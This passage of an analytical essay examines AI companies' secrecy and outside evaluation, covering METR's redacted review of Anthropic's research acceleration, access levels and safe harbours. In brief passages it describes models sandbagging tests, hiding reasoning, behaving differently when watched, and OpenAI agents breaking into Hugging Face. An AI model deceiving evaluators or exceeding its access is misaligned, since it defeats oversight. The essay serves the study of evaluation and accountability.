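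To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how many flaws older models find for the same money. Carlini and colleagues had published a similar comparison. With one attempt at each of about 7,000 targets, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the milder kinds, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for older Claude models. But Anthropic ran the test on a private benchmark, and the result partly measures skill at exploiting flaws. A fuller comparison would do little to help hackers, so the risk of misuse is a weak reason not to publish one.

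Anthropic withheld details of individual flaws but promised to publish them within 135 days of reporting each flaw. In the meantime, it published commitments that would let readers check the details later. By 2 November, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), it had reported 5,087 flaws. It knew of repairs for only 629, but it was publishing details as each deadline passed.

The restriction on the model itself ended more abruptly. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. On 9 June it released one, Fable 5, with safeguards meant to block hacking, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had always said it would end the restriction once better safeguards were ready, so the release was consistent with its stated reason for withholding. But the claim that the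 safeguards had become strong enough in 18 days was new and needed its own evidence.

Anthropic gave the model to 150 more organizations in June but declined to name them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*. The security argument for this is that hackers might target those organizations to get at the model. But without the names, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic favoured its own customers.

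### An excuse is not evidence

A good reason for withholding evidence can clear a company of evasion, but it doesn't show that the company's claim is true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a claim is true. If the reason is good, and companies with true and false claims are equally likely to withhold evidence because of it, the estimate should stay at 60%. If the reason is poor, and companies with false claims are twice as likely to use it, the estimate should fall to 43%. Seeing the evidence and finding it solid might raise the estimate to 95%.

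A good reason for secrecy is not evidence for the claim, and people easily miss this when the reason is itself alarming. "We can't show you because it is too dangerous" sounds like evidence of danger, but a company that had fooled itself could say it just as sincerely. In April, readers had little cause to accuse Anthropic of evasion over the unrepaired flaws, but they had mostly its word that there were thousands. By June they could believe more because outsiders had tested the model and partners had reported what it found, although the reason for secrecy was no better than it had been in April.

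Withholding a product is different from withholding evidence about it. A company that keeps a valuable model off the market gives up sales, which suggests that it believes its own warning, and Schneier and Lie took Anthropic's decision as evidence of seriousness for this reason. A company loses much less revenue by keeping its test data private. Even lost sales are evidence only that the company believes its warning, not that the warning is correct, and they have to be weighed against the publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Simon Willison spoke for many software developers who would have liked to use the model when he called the delay a reasonable trade-off. He relied partly on his own judgment that the security risks were credible, so a reader without his expertise would have needed other grounds for agreeing.

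### Is the excuse self-serving?

Critics can object that AI companies created the obstacles they now cite. A company that intended to publish would have negotiated data licences that allowed it, and chosen a business that didn't depend on secret methods. One that chose secrecy is responsible for the restrictions that followed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all depend on selling access to closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, so arguing for secrecy on safety grounds also tends to serve their financial interests.

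The companies can reply that disclosure would do harm whatever their motives for secrecy. If Anthropic published an unrepaired flaw in hospital software, criminals could exploit it, even if Anthropic had previously kept it secret only for money. A careful developer that published its training methods might also help a careless one catch up, which would speed up AI development when both should be moving more slowly. No single company can solve that problem by being open on its own.

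The argument that disclosure would help attackers is convincing for the items that would in fact help them. The argument that it would help careless rivals is weaker, partly because the company benefits from judging its competitors careless, and partly because the argument justifies withholding methods much better than withholding safety results. Both arguments also weaken with time. If Epoch's estimate is right, an ordinary trend would have produced a model as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks by about November 2026, so secrecy could delay the danger only by months.

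The objection does change who should pay for a substitute. A company that profits from secrecy has little reason to complain if outsiders expect it to fund independent testing, set deadlines for disclosure, or publish totals where it can't publish details. It could do all of this without giving criminals anything useful.

### Asking the public to act

Someone who buys a chatbot subscription can cancel it, and loses only a little money if the company exaggerated. A company that asks for a new law, or asks every hospital to replace its software, is asking people to bear much larger burdens on the strength of its claims, and many of them never chose to deal with it. It seems fair to expect more evidence from that company than from one that merely sells a product. *Transparency in Public Science* (Jasanoff, 2006) describes a belief, common in advanced democracies, that openness is essential both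 to scientific progress and to science's relations with society. A software seller can plausibly say that it isn't doing public science, but not once it wants its private findings to guide public decisions.

How much more evidence Anthropic should provide depends on what it asks for. In May, it urged software makers to repair flaws faster and users to install updates promptly, and admitted that none of this advice was new. The advice would be sensible even if Mythos Preview were half as capable as Anthropic said, so people could follow it without first settling how capable the model is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments. These controls would cost chip makers and their customers a great deal, so any part of the case for them that rests on what Anthropic has seen inside its own models needs evidence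 that lawmakers, or experts they trust, can examine.

If companies could warn of a danger only after publishing proof, some would say nothing, and the public would be worse informed than if it had heard an unproven warning. Companies should be free to warn early, provided they admit what they can't yet show and let someone independent check it.

The same standard should apply to claims that a model is safe. If the model could help someone attack a power grid, a company that calls it safe is asking everyone who uses electricity to accept a risk, and most of them aren't customers who could cancel.

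## Who outside the companies may look, and on what terms?

Outsiders can examine a company's secret evidence only if the company allows it or the law requires it. Anyone can use a released chatbot, but very few organizations can study a model's inner workings, read internal documents or question staff. That access grew considerably in 2026, but the company still usually chooses who gets it, and it can often remove passages from their reports before publication.

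### Users and independent researchers

Ordinary customers have the least access. If a company says its model never explains how to break into a power grid, a user can refute the claim by getting one such explanation, but failing to get one shows little because the behaviour may be rare. If it happens once in 10,000 conversations, someone who tries 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance. Companies cap how many queries an account can send. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that these caps can keep outsiders from getting statistically reliable results, and that safeguards on the public product can hide what the underlying model can do.

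OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give selected researchers free credits. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 per project. Credits pay for more queries but don't let researchers see anything a customer can't. The programmes are more useful if the company also lifts its query caps or exempts researchers from its rules against requesting dangerous material. Researchers choose their own questions and can usually publish what they like, but the company decides who takes part and can close their accounts.

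Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but safety testers need to make such attempts. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would produce near-copies of film frames. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A company offering a legal safe harbour promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. A company offering a technical safe harbour also promises not to suspend their accounts. An independent body might decide who counts as a genuine researcher.

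In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also recommend safe harbours, but only for people who follow established good practice, so that a careless tester remains liable for harm. A safe harbour makes it less risky for a researcher to use the access she already has, but doesn't give her more access.

### Testing a model before release

In black-box testing, evaluators send queries to a model and read its answers without seeing the calculations behind them. A company can let them do this before release, on a version with its filters turned off. They may then find a dangerous ability that the company missed, while there is still time to act on it. But if the model fails a hacking test, they can't easily tell whether it lacked the skill, refused to help or deliberately did badly.

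Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can help separate these explanations. An evaluator might read in a trace that the model knew the answer and decided to leave it out. But traces don't always reflect the model's reasoning faithfully, and some insiders told Mills that certain unreleased models hid their reasoning.

Models can sometimes also detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless to evaluators and behave differently after release. It argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including "white-box" access.

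Grey-box access lets evaluators see some of a model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator can see that a forbidden word has a one-in-10,000 chance of coming next without running the model until the word appears. White-box access lets evaluators see all the internals and train the model further. If a model that failed a hacking test passes after a little extra training, it probably had most of the skill already. But complete access to a model doesn't show whether the company's own staff use it without safeguards.

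Evaluators also need time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest evaluations run for more than 20 business days. Rushed evaluators may miss a bug in a test that makes a capable model look incapable, or they may exaggerate the danger without time to repeat a surprising result.

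### Documents, staff and embedding

Some evaluators read a company's internal records as well as testing its models. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR received an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence behind a ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions that its own assessment would depend on, but could not publish the answers at the time. An evaluator can use records like these to find out whether a published summary is rosier than the results behind it, but not to detect an error that runs through all the records or a bad result that the company left out.

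For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. This let METR examine more than released products. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public information could appear in the public report.

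Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and talk directly to staff. If a company's policy requires a safety check before employees start using a new model, someone reading documents sees the policy, but an embedded evaluator may see a hurried team skip the check. Embedded evaluators can still miss meetings that nobody tells them about.

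Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to private information. They define four levels of assurance, or how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors take much of what the company says on trust, and they can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that current audits reached the lowest level at best and that the top two were not yet feasible. Some of the contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain if auditing becomes common, but their modest view of existing audits does little to promote those organizations' current work.

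A company can change a model, or the software around it, within days of an audit. They therefore also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when an assumption no longer holds. An embedded evaluator is well placed to notice changes to the model or its software.

### The promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company embed outside evaluators, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days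 later that they should have "editorial independence". It also planned to let outside groups test models during training.

Anthropic was among the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which pledged them to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, set conditions for outside evaluation. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

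The companies were less generous in private negotiations than in their public promises. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two main sources said the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. According to Stan's summary, both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

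Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removed secret details and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts. These replies partly confirm the account, since a company can block a report that needs its approval.

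Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The six evaluators can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The talks had begun to shift before Reuters published, so the article may not have caused the change.

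Anthropic's earlier terms gave it more power. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that the company could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, making only small changes after its feedback. But readers of a published review can't know how many others a company has blocked.

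Visible redactions do less damage than hidden ones because readers at least know that something is missing. METR may say whether Anthropic has redacted a report and whether the report's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

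### Could evaluators carry secrets to rivals?

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people who review several companies might accidentally pass knowledge between them. For example, an evaluator who learns at one company that a promising training method failed could save another company months of work with a casual remark. Evaluators' computers are also vulnerable to attack. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

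Other industries have ways to show secrets to outsiders. In a clean room, which may be a physical room or a locked-down computer system, reviewers can study material but not take it away. A clean team is a small group that sees the most sensitive material and passes on only conclusions its colleagues are allowed to know. Companies considering a merger use clean teams to assess each other without learning a competitor's prices. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which a few auditors would examine certain information on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Those auditors' colleagues would have to trust their interpretation of it.

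Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed having company employees observe embedded evaluation teams, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both measures could make leaks less likely, but staff may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is listening. An evaluator confined to one company also can't compare its practices with a rival's, and has more to lose if that company asks her to leave.

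Deciding what outsiders may see is harder when the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, competitors want to know how much computing power a company uses for training, and so does anyone trying to predict how fast its models will improve. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions. Still, competition is a poor reason to control an evaluator's conclusions or withhold test results.

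### Who chooses, and who pays?

An evaluator that depends on a company for money or future access has a reason to judge it leniently. Evaluation arrangements in 2026 differed in how much control they left to the company.

| Arrangement | Chooses the evaluator | Pays | Sets the questions | Can end access | Controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher credits | Company | Company | Researcher, within company rules | Company | Researcher |
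| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No published standard | Anthropic | Anthropic may have to approve reports at first |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | British government | Taxpayers | Institute | Company | Institute, leaving out sensitive details |
| Evaluation under the EU's AI Act | European Commission | EU | Commission | Commission | Commission, subject to confidentiality rules |

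Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and it had already announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Under Anthropic's own October criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly.

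An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that view. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found in 2013 that these auditors had reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Because the researchers made these changes together, the effect of payment alone is unknown.

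METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, only free tokens (units of model use), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Payment is the most obvious conflict of interest, but not the only possible one. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger Gyges cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared office hosts some of those employees. Gyges also says METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

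Gyges is right that Anthropic can send METR away, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. But METR can still be a useful witness without the power to stop Anthropic. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, outsiders would probably notice and could infer that the report was the reason. METR's friendships are harder for outsiders to assess, which is one reason to want several evaluators with different backgrounds. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. With more evaluators to choose from, though, companies might shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would discourage this with standard contracts, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

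Rivals can also test each other's AI. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes a further attempt to cooperate. A rival has the expertise and doesn't need the other company's money, but it has a motive to exaggerate flaws, or to overlook them if it hopes the other company will do the same.

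### Access is not evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, addresses how to make evaluators' results useful now that companies have promised to let them in. The distinction in the title is a good one. Access gives an evaluator a chance to collect evidence, but the public learns something only if she runs a test the company could have failed and reports the result.

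A report that embedded evaluators found no serious safety problem is reassuring only if they would probably have found a real one. If they had a 90% chance of finding it, a reader who thought a problem was 50% likely should lower that estimate to 9%. If they had only a 20% chance, even after months inside the company, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

For some of the gravest risks, nobody knows which of these figures is closer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A good score on a safety benchmark may mean only that the model was trained to do well on that benchmark. She therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing". The auditors in Gujarat could measure smoke with an established procedure, so a second team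 could catch a false reading, but embedded evaluators often have to develop a method before they can measure anything.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, readers don't have to rely as much on the first team's judgment.

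### When governments want to look

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the companies. These government bodies don't need the companies' money, and they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons or hacking that private evaluators lack. But a company that disliked their findings could decline to share its next model unless a law required it to.

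European law goes further. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but that the Code doesn't say what any of these involves. They propose three levels:

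- black-box access and minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update;
- grey-box access and substantial information, for a model that is much more capable than the last;
- white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the results.

This is their interpretation, not the EU's, so a company could still argue that a few days of black-box testing is appropriate for a major new model. The Code also includes a kind of safe harbour, in which companies promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators for testing in good faith and publishing what they find.

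Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can fine a company that refuses. The company cannot choose a friendly evaluator for these evaluations, but confidentiality rules still limit what the public learns. A separate EU law lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Independent researchers have no comparable general right to examine AI models.

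California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to say how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The law lets developers redact the documents they must publish if this protects trade secrets or security. They must then describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later use that text to check whether the stated reason for a redaction was honest.

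NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), part of a report by the Commerce Department agency, said that independent evaluators would sometimes need access to AI systems. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy about the tests may be justified, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But the rules for deciding which models to test, and what happens to one that fails, don't seem to need the same protection. Unless the government publishes these, people who hear that a model went through government testing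 can't tell whether it could have failed.

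## What happened when an evaluator saw evidence the public could not?

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The speedup matters because a company whose models help build better models could improve them faster and faster, leaving less time to find out whether each one is safe. Much of the evidence is proprietary, including the test scores of models that Anthropic has not released. METR saw a great deal of it, but Anthropic removed most of the important parts before publication.

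### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI.

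The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), quotes METR's fuller list of what it received, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) highlights a more mundane item, the date on which a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders usually date progress by product launches, so they miss any model that the company used internally but never released.

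METR worked only from records and interviews. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR's conclusions therefore depend on Anthropic having measured its own models correctly. METR's donors paid for the work, and METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse the data.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. Anthropic wasn't reacting to a bad verdict, because METR had not yet reached one, but it presumably had some idea of what its own figures would show. It may have had an innocent reason, such as figures that were hard to compile. Readers know about the missing check only because METR disclosed it.

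### How fast were the models improving?

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), reports that the estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work, such as deciding which research problem is worth pursuing, could be slower. METR's staff did not all agree about the findings.

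The main published evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic keeps its own version of an index that Epoch AI designed. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had climbed the index before and after October 2025. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, for instance, a ratio of 1.9 would mean that it was now rising by 19. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimates:

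| Measure | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

A figure of 1.9 would mean that Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year, while 1.1 would mean that it barely accelerated, so the result depends a good deal on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful because the newest models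 already get most of the answers right.

METR then tried to work out the cause. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought something other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR described this judgment as substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would be only 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's contribution.

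It also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that AI might do so soon.

Some of this would have been hard to learn from outside. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, a figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. He also says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, their finding is more credible than it would be from an evaluator who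 had been predicting acceleration for years.

### What Anthropic removed

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Before publication, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information without METR's consent, but METR could still disclose that information had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it.

METR reported that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. Three weeks earlier, it had given a similar reason for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work, and said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it did. An evaluator can gain that understanding without the public learning much more than before.

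METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods rather than more computing power), or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but METR said that the table and notes elsewhere in the report covered every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers therefore know, for example, that METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but not whether those estimates were high or low.

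Anthropic's reason fits these items fairly well. A rival that knew how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving would know how much it could gain by improving its own, and details of Anthropic's bottlenecks might help it decide where to spend money. Competition would have been a weaker reason to withhold the benchmark results, which Anthropic let METR publish. It's harder to tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to, because only METR and Anthropic can compare each deleted passage with the reason for deleting it.

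Anthropic let METR publish an alarming conclusion, so the redactions don't look like an attempt to hide the main bad news. They could still hide how alarming the evidence is. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. METR itself was more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

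This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. An equally honest expert who saw the same files might have reached a different estimate. If METR had seen one decisive measurement, readers would have needed to trust little more than that it reported the result honestly. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

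### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic had already told the public, in a risk report published in August, that Claude wrote a large majority of the code that went into its products and internal systems, and that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the claim in similar terms.

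METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but Brinsa reports that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

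These figures and METR's headline estimate measure different things. Anthropic asked how much faster its research was than it would be without AI. METR's estimate of a doubling compares recent progress with an earlier period, when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI. It could both be true that progress had doubled since that earlier period and that AI had not quite doubled it compared with having no AI. The useful comparison is therefore between Anthropic's two versions, which addressed the same question.

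The public sentence was literally consistent with the private estimate, because 1.97 is less than 2. Anthropic could also say that it had reason to think its estimate was too high. But "not yet by a factor of 2" is also consistent with a speed-up of 1.3, and readers could not tell that the company's best guess was close to 2 or that it thought it might have passed that threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That wording probably would not have helped a competitor much, since Anthropic had already said that the speed-up was significant.

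The public version was therefore a little misleading, but Anthropic was not hiding the general trend. In September, its chief executive publicly said that AI's growing ability to build its successors was a main reason for the industry to slow down.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed their early-warning threshold, and, as Chan and Huamani report, it said that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way. METR could have suspected this without access to the private version, but it could hardly have shown it.

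In May, METR (2026) had already criticized the reasoning in the previous risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR complained that the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based only on the evidence in it, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

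METR also prepared an updated review to match the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and advised readers to use the original. Otherwise, when a company corrects its report after criticism, later readers may not understand what the critic objected to.

### The case for publishing the evidence

In August 2026, METR published an investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR released much more of its evidence than it later could for Anthropic. It described its methods in an appendix but withheld its code and prompts. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that anyone who read the report carefully could judge what it meant about as well as she could.

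The difference in subject probably explains some of this. Knowing how a group of agents behaved during a break-in doesn't help a rival much in training a better model, whereas METR's work at Anthropic was about the training itself. Evaluators may therefore find it easier to publish evidence about accidents than evidence about how quickly the technology is advancing.

Cotra gives three arguments for her ideal of "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion so that readers can judge it themselves. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to accept its view on difficult scientific questions.

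**Companies need to learn from one another.** Cotra thinks AI will eventually need shared safety standards, and companies can't agree on these unless each knows what the others do in enough detail to try it. Competitors find it legally and socially awkward to exchange such details privately, so they learn mostly from published documents, which tend to be too vague. This is a strong argument for publishing methods of monitoring or controlling AI, but a weak one for publishing what Anthropic removed in November, because Anthropic's complaint was that other companies would learn from it.

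Scientists who don't work for AI companies bring different ideas and different incentives. They would suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less than the companies' employees from moving faster. At present they know too little about what happens inside the companies to take much part in the discussion. For example, an economist who studies productivity might improve on or refute METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration if she could see the data.

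**Readers need to be able to judge the evaluators.** If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the investigation was careful, and a company can choose a friendly evaluator without readers noticing. An evaluator that has to explain its evidence and methods risks embarrassment if the work is poor. This objection applies most strongly to the November redactions. METR published some of its reasoning, but outsiders can't assess how well it handled the evidence it considered most important.

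Cotra accepts that evaluators will never publish everything, since they have limited time and companies have intellectual property to protect. But she thinks the field needs new evidence about risk more urgently than verification of companies' current claims, most of which are too vague to verify.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because of the social ties METR has disclosed. Gyges compares METR with accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands, and Gyges thinks most of METR's employees did not work directly on evaluations.

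Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which those companies sell, and Gyges thinks the tokens it receives are worth millions of dollars. Gyges doesn't suggest that METR would resell them, only that it can't call itself financially independent while it accepts them. Gyges also points to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organization from which METR later separated. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded.

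In November, METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. However, METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It could presumably survive without any one company's tokens, though a large budget doesn't resolve a concern about where the money comes from.

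These ties weaken some of METR's findings more than others. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether progress has doubled, and an evaluator that follows the evidence would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. After such a report, the reader should be 80% confident that progress has doubled. Suppose there is also a one-in-four chance that the evaluator says whatever the company wants. If the company wants a report of doubling, the reader's confidence should be only 68%. If the company wants the opposite, the reader's confidence should still be 80%, because an evaluator trying to please the company would not have reported a doubling.

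Anthropic's interest in the main finding was mixed. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. The finding also supported its chief executive's argument that the whole industry should slow down. But it was awkward for a company calling for restraint to be accelerating. A reader who worries about METR's friendships therefore has reason to discount the finding somewhat.

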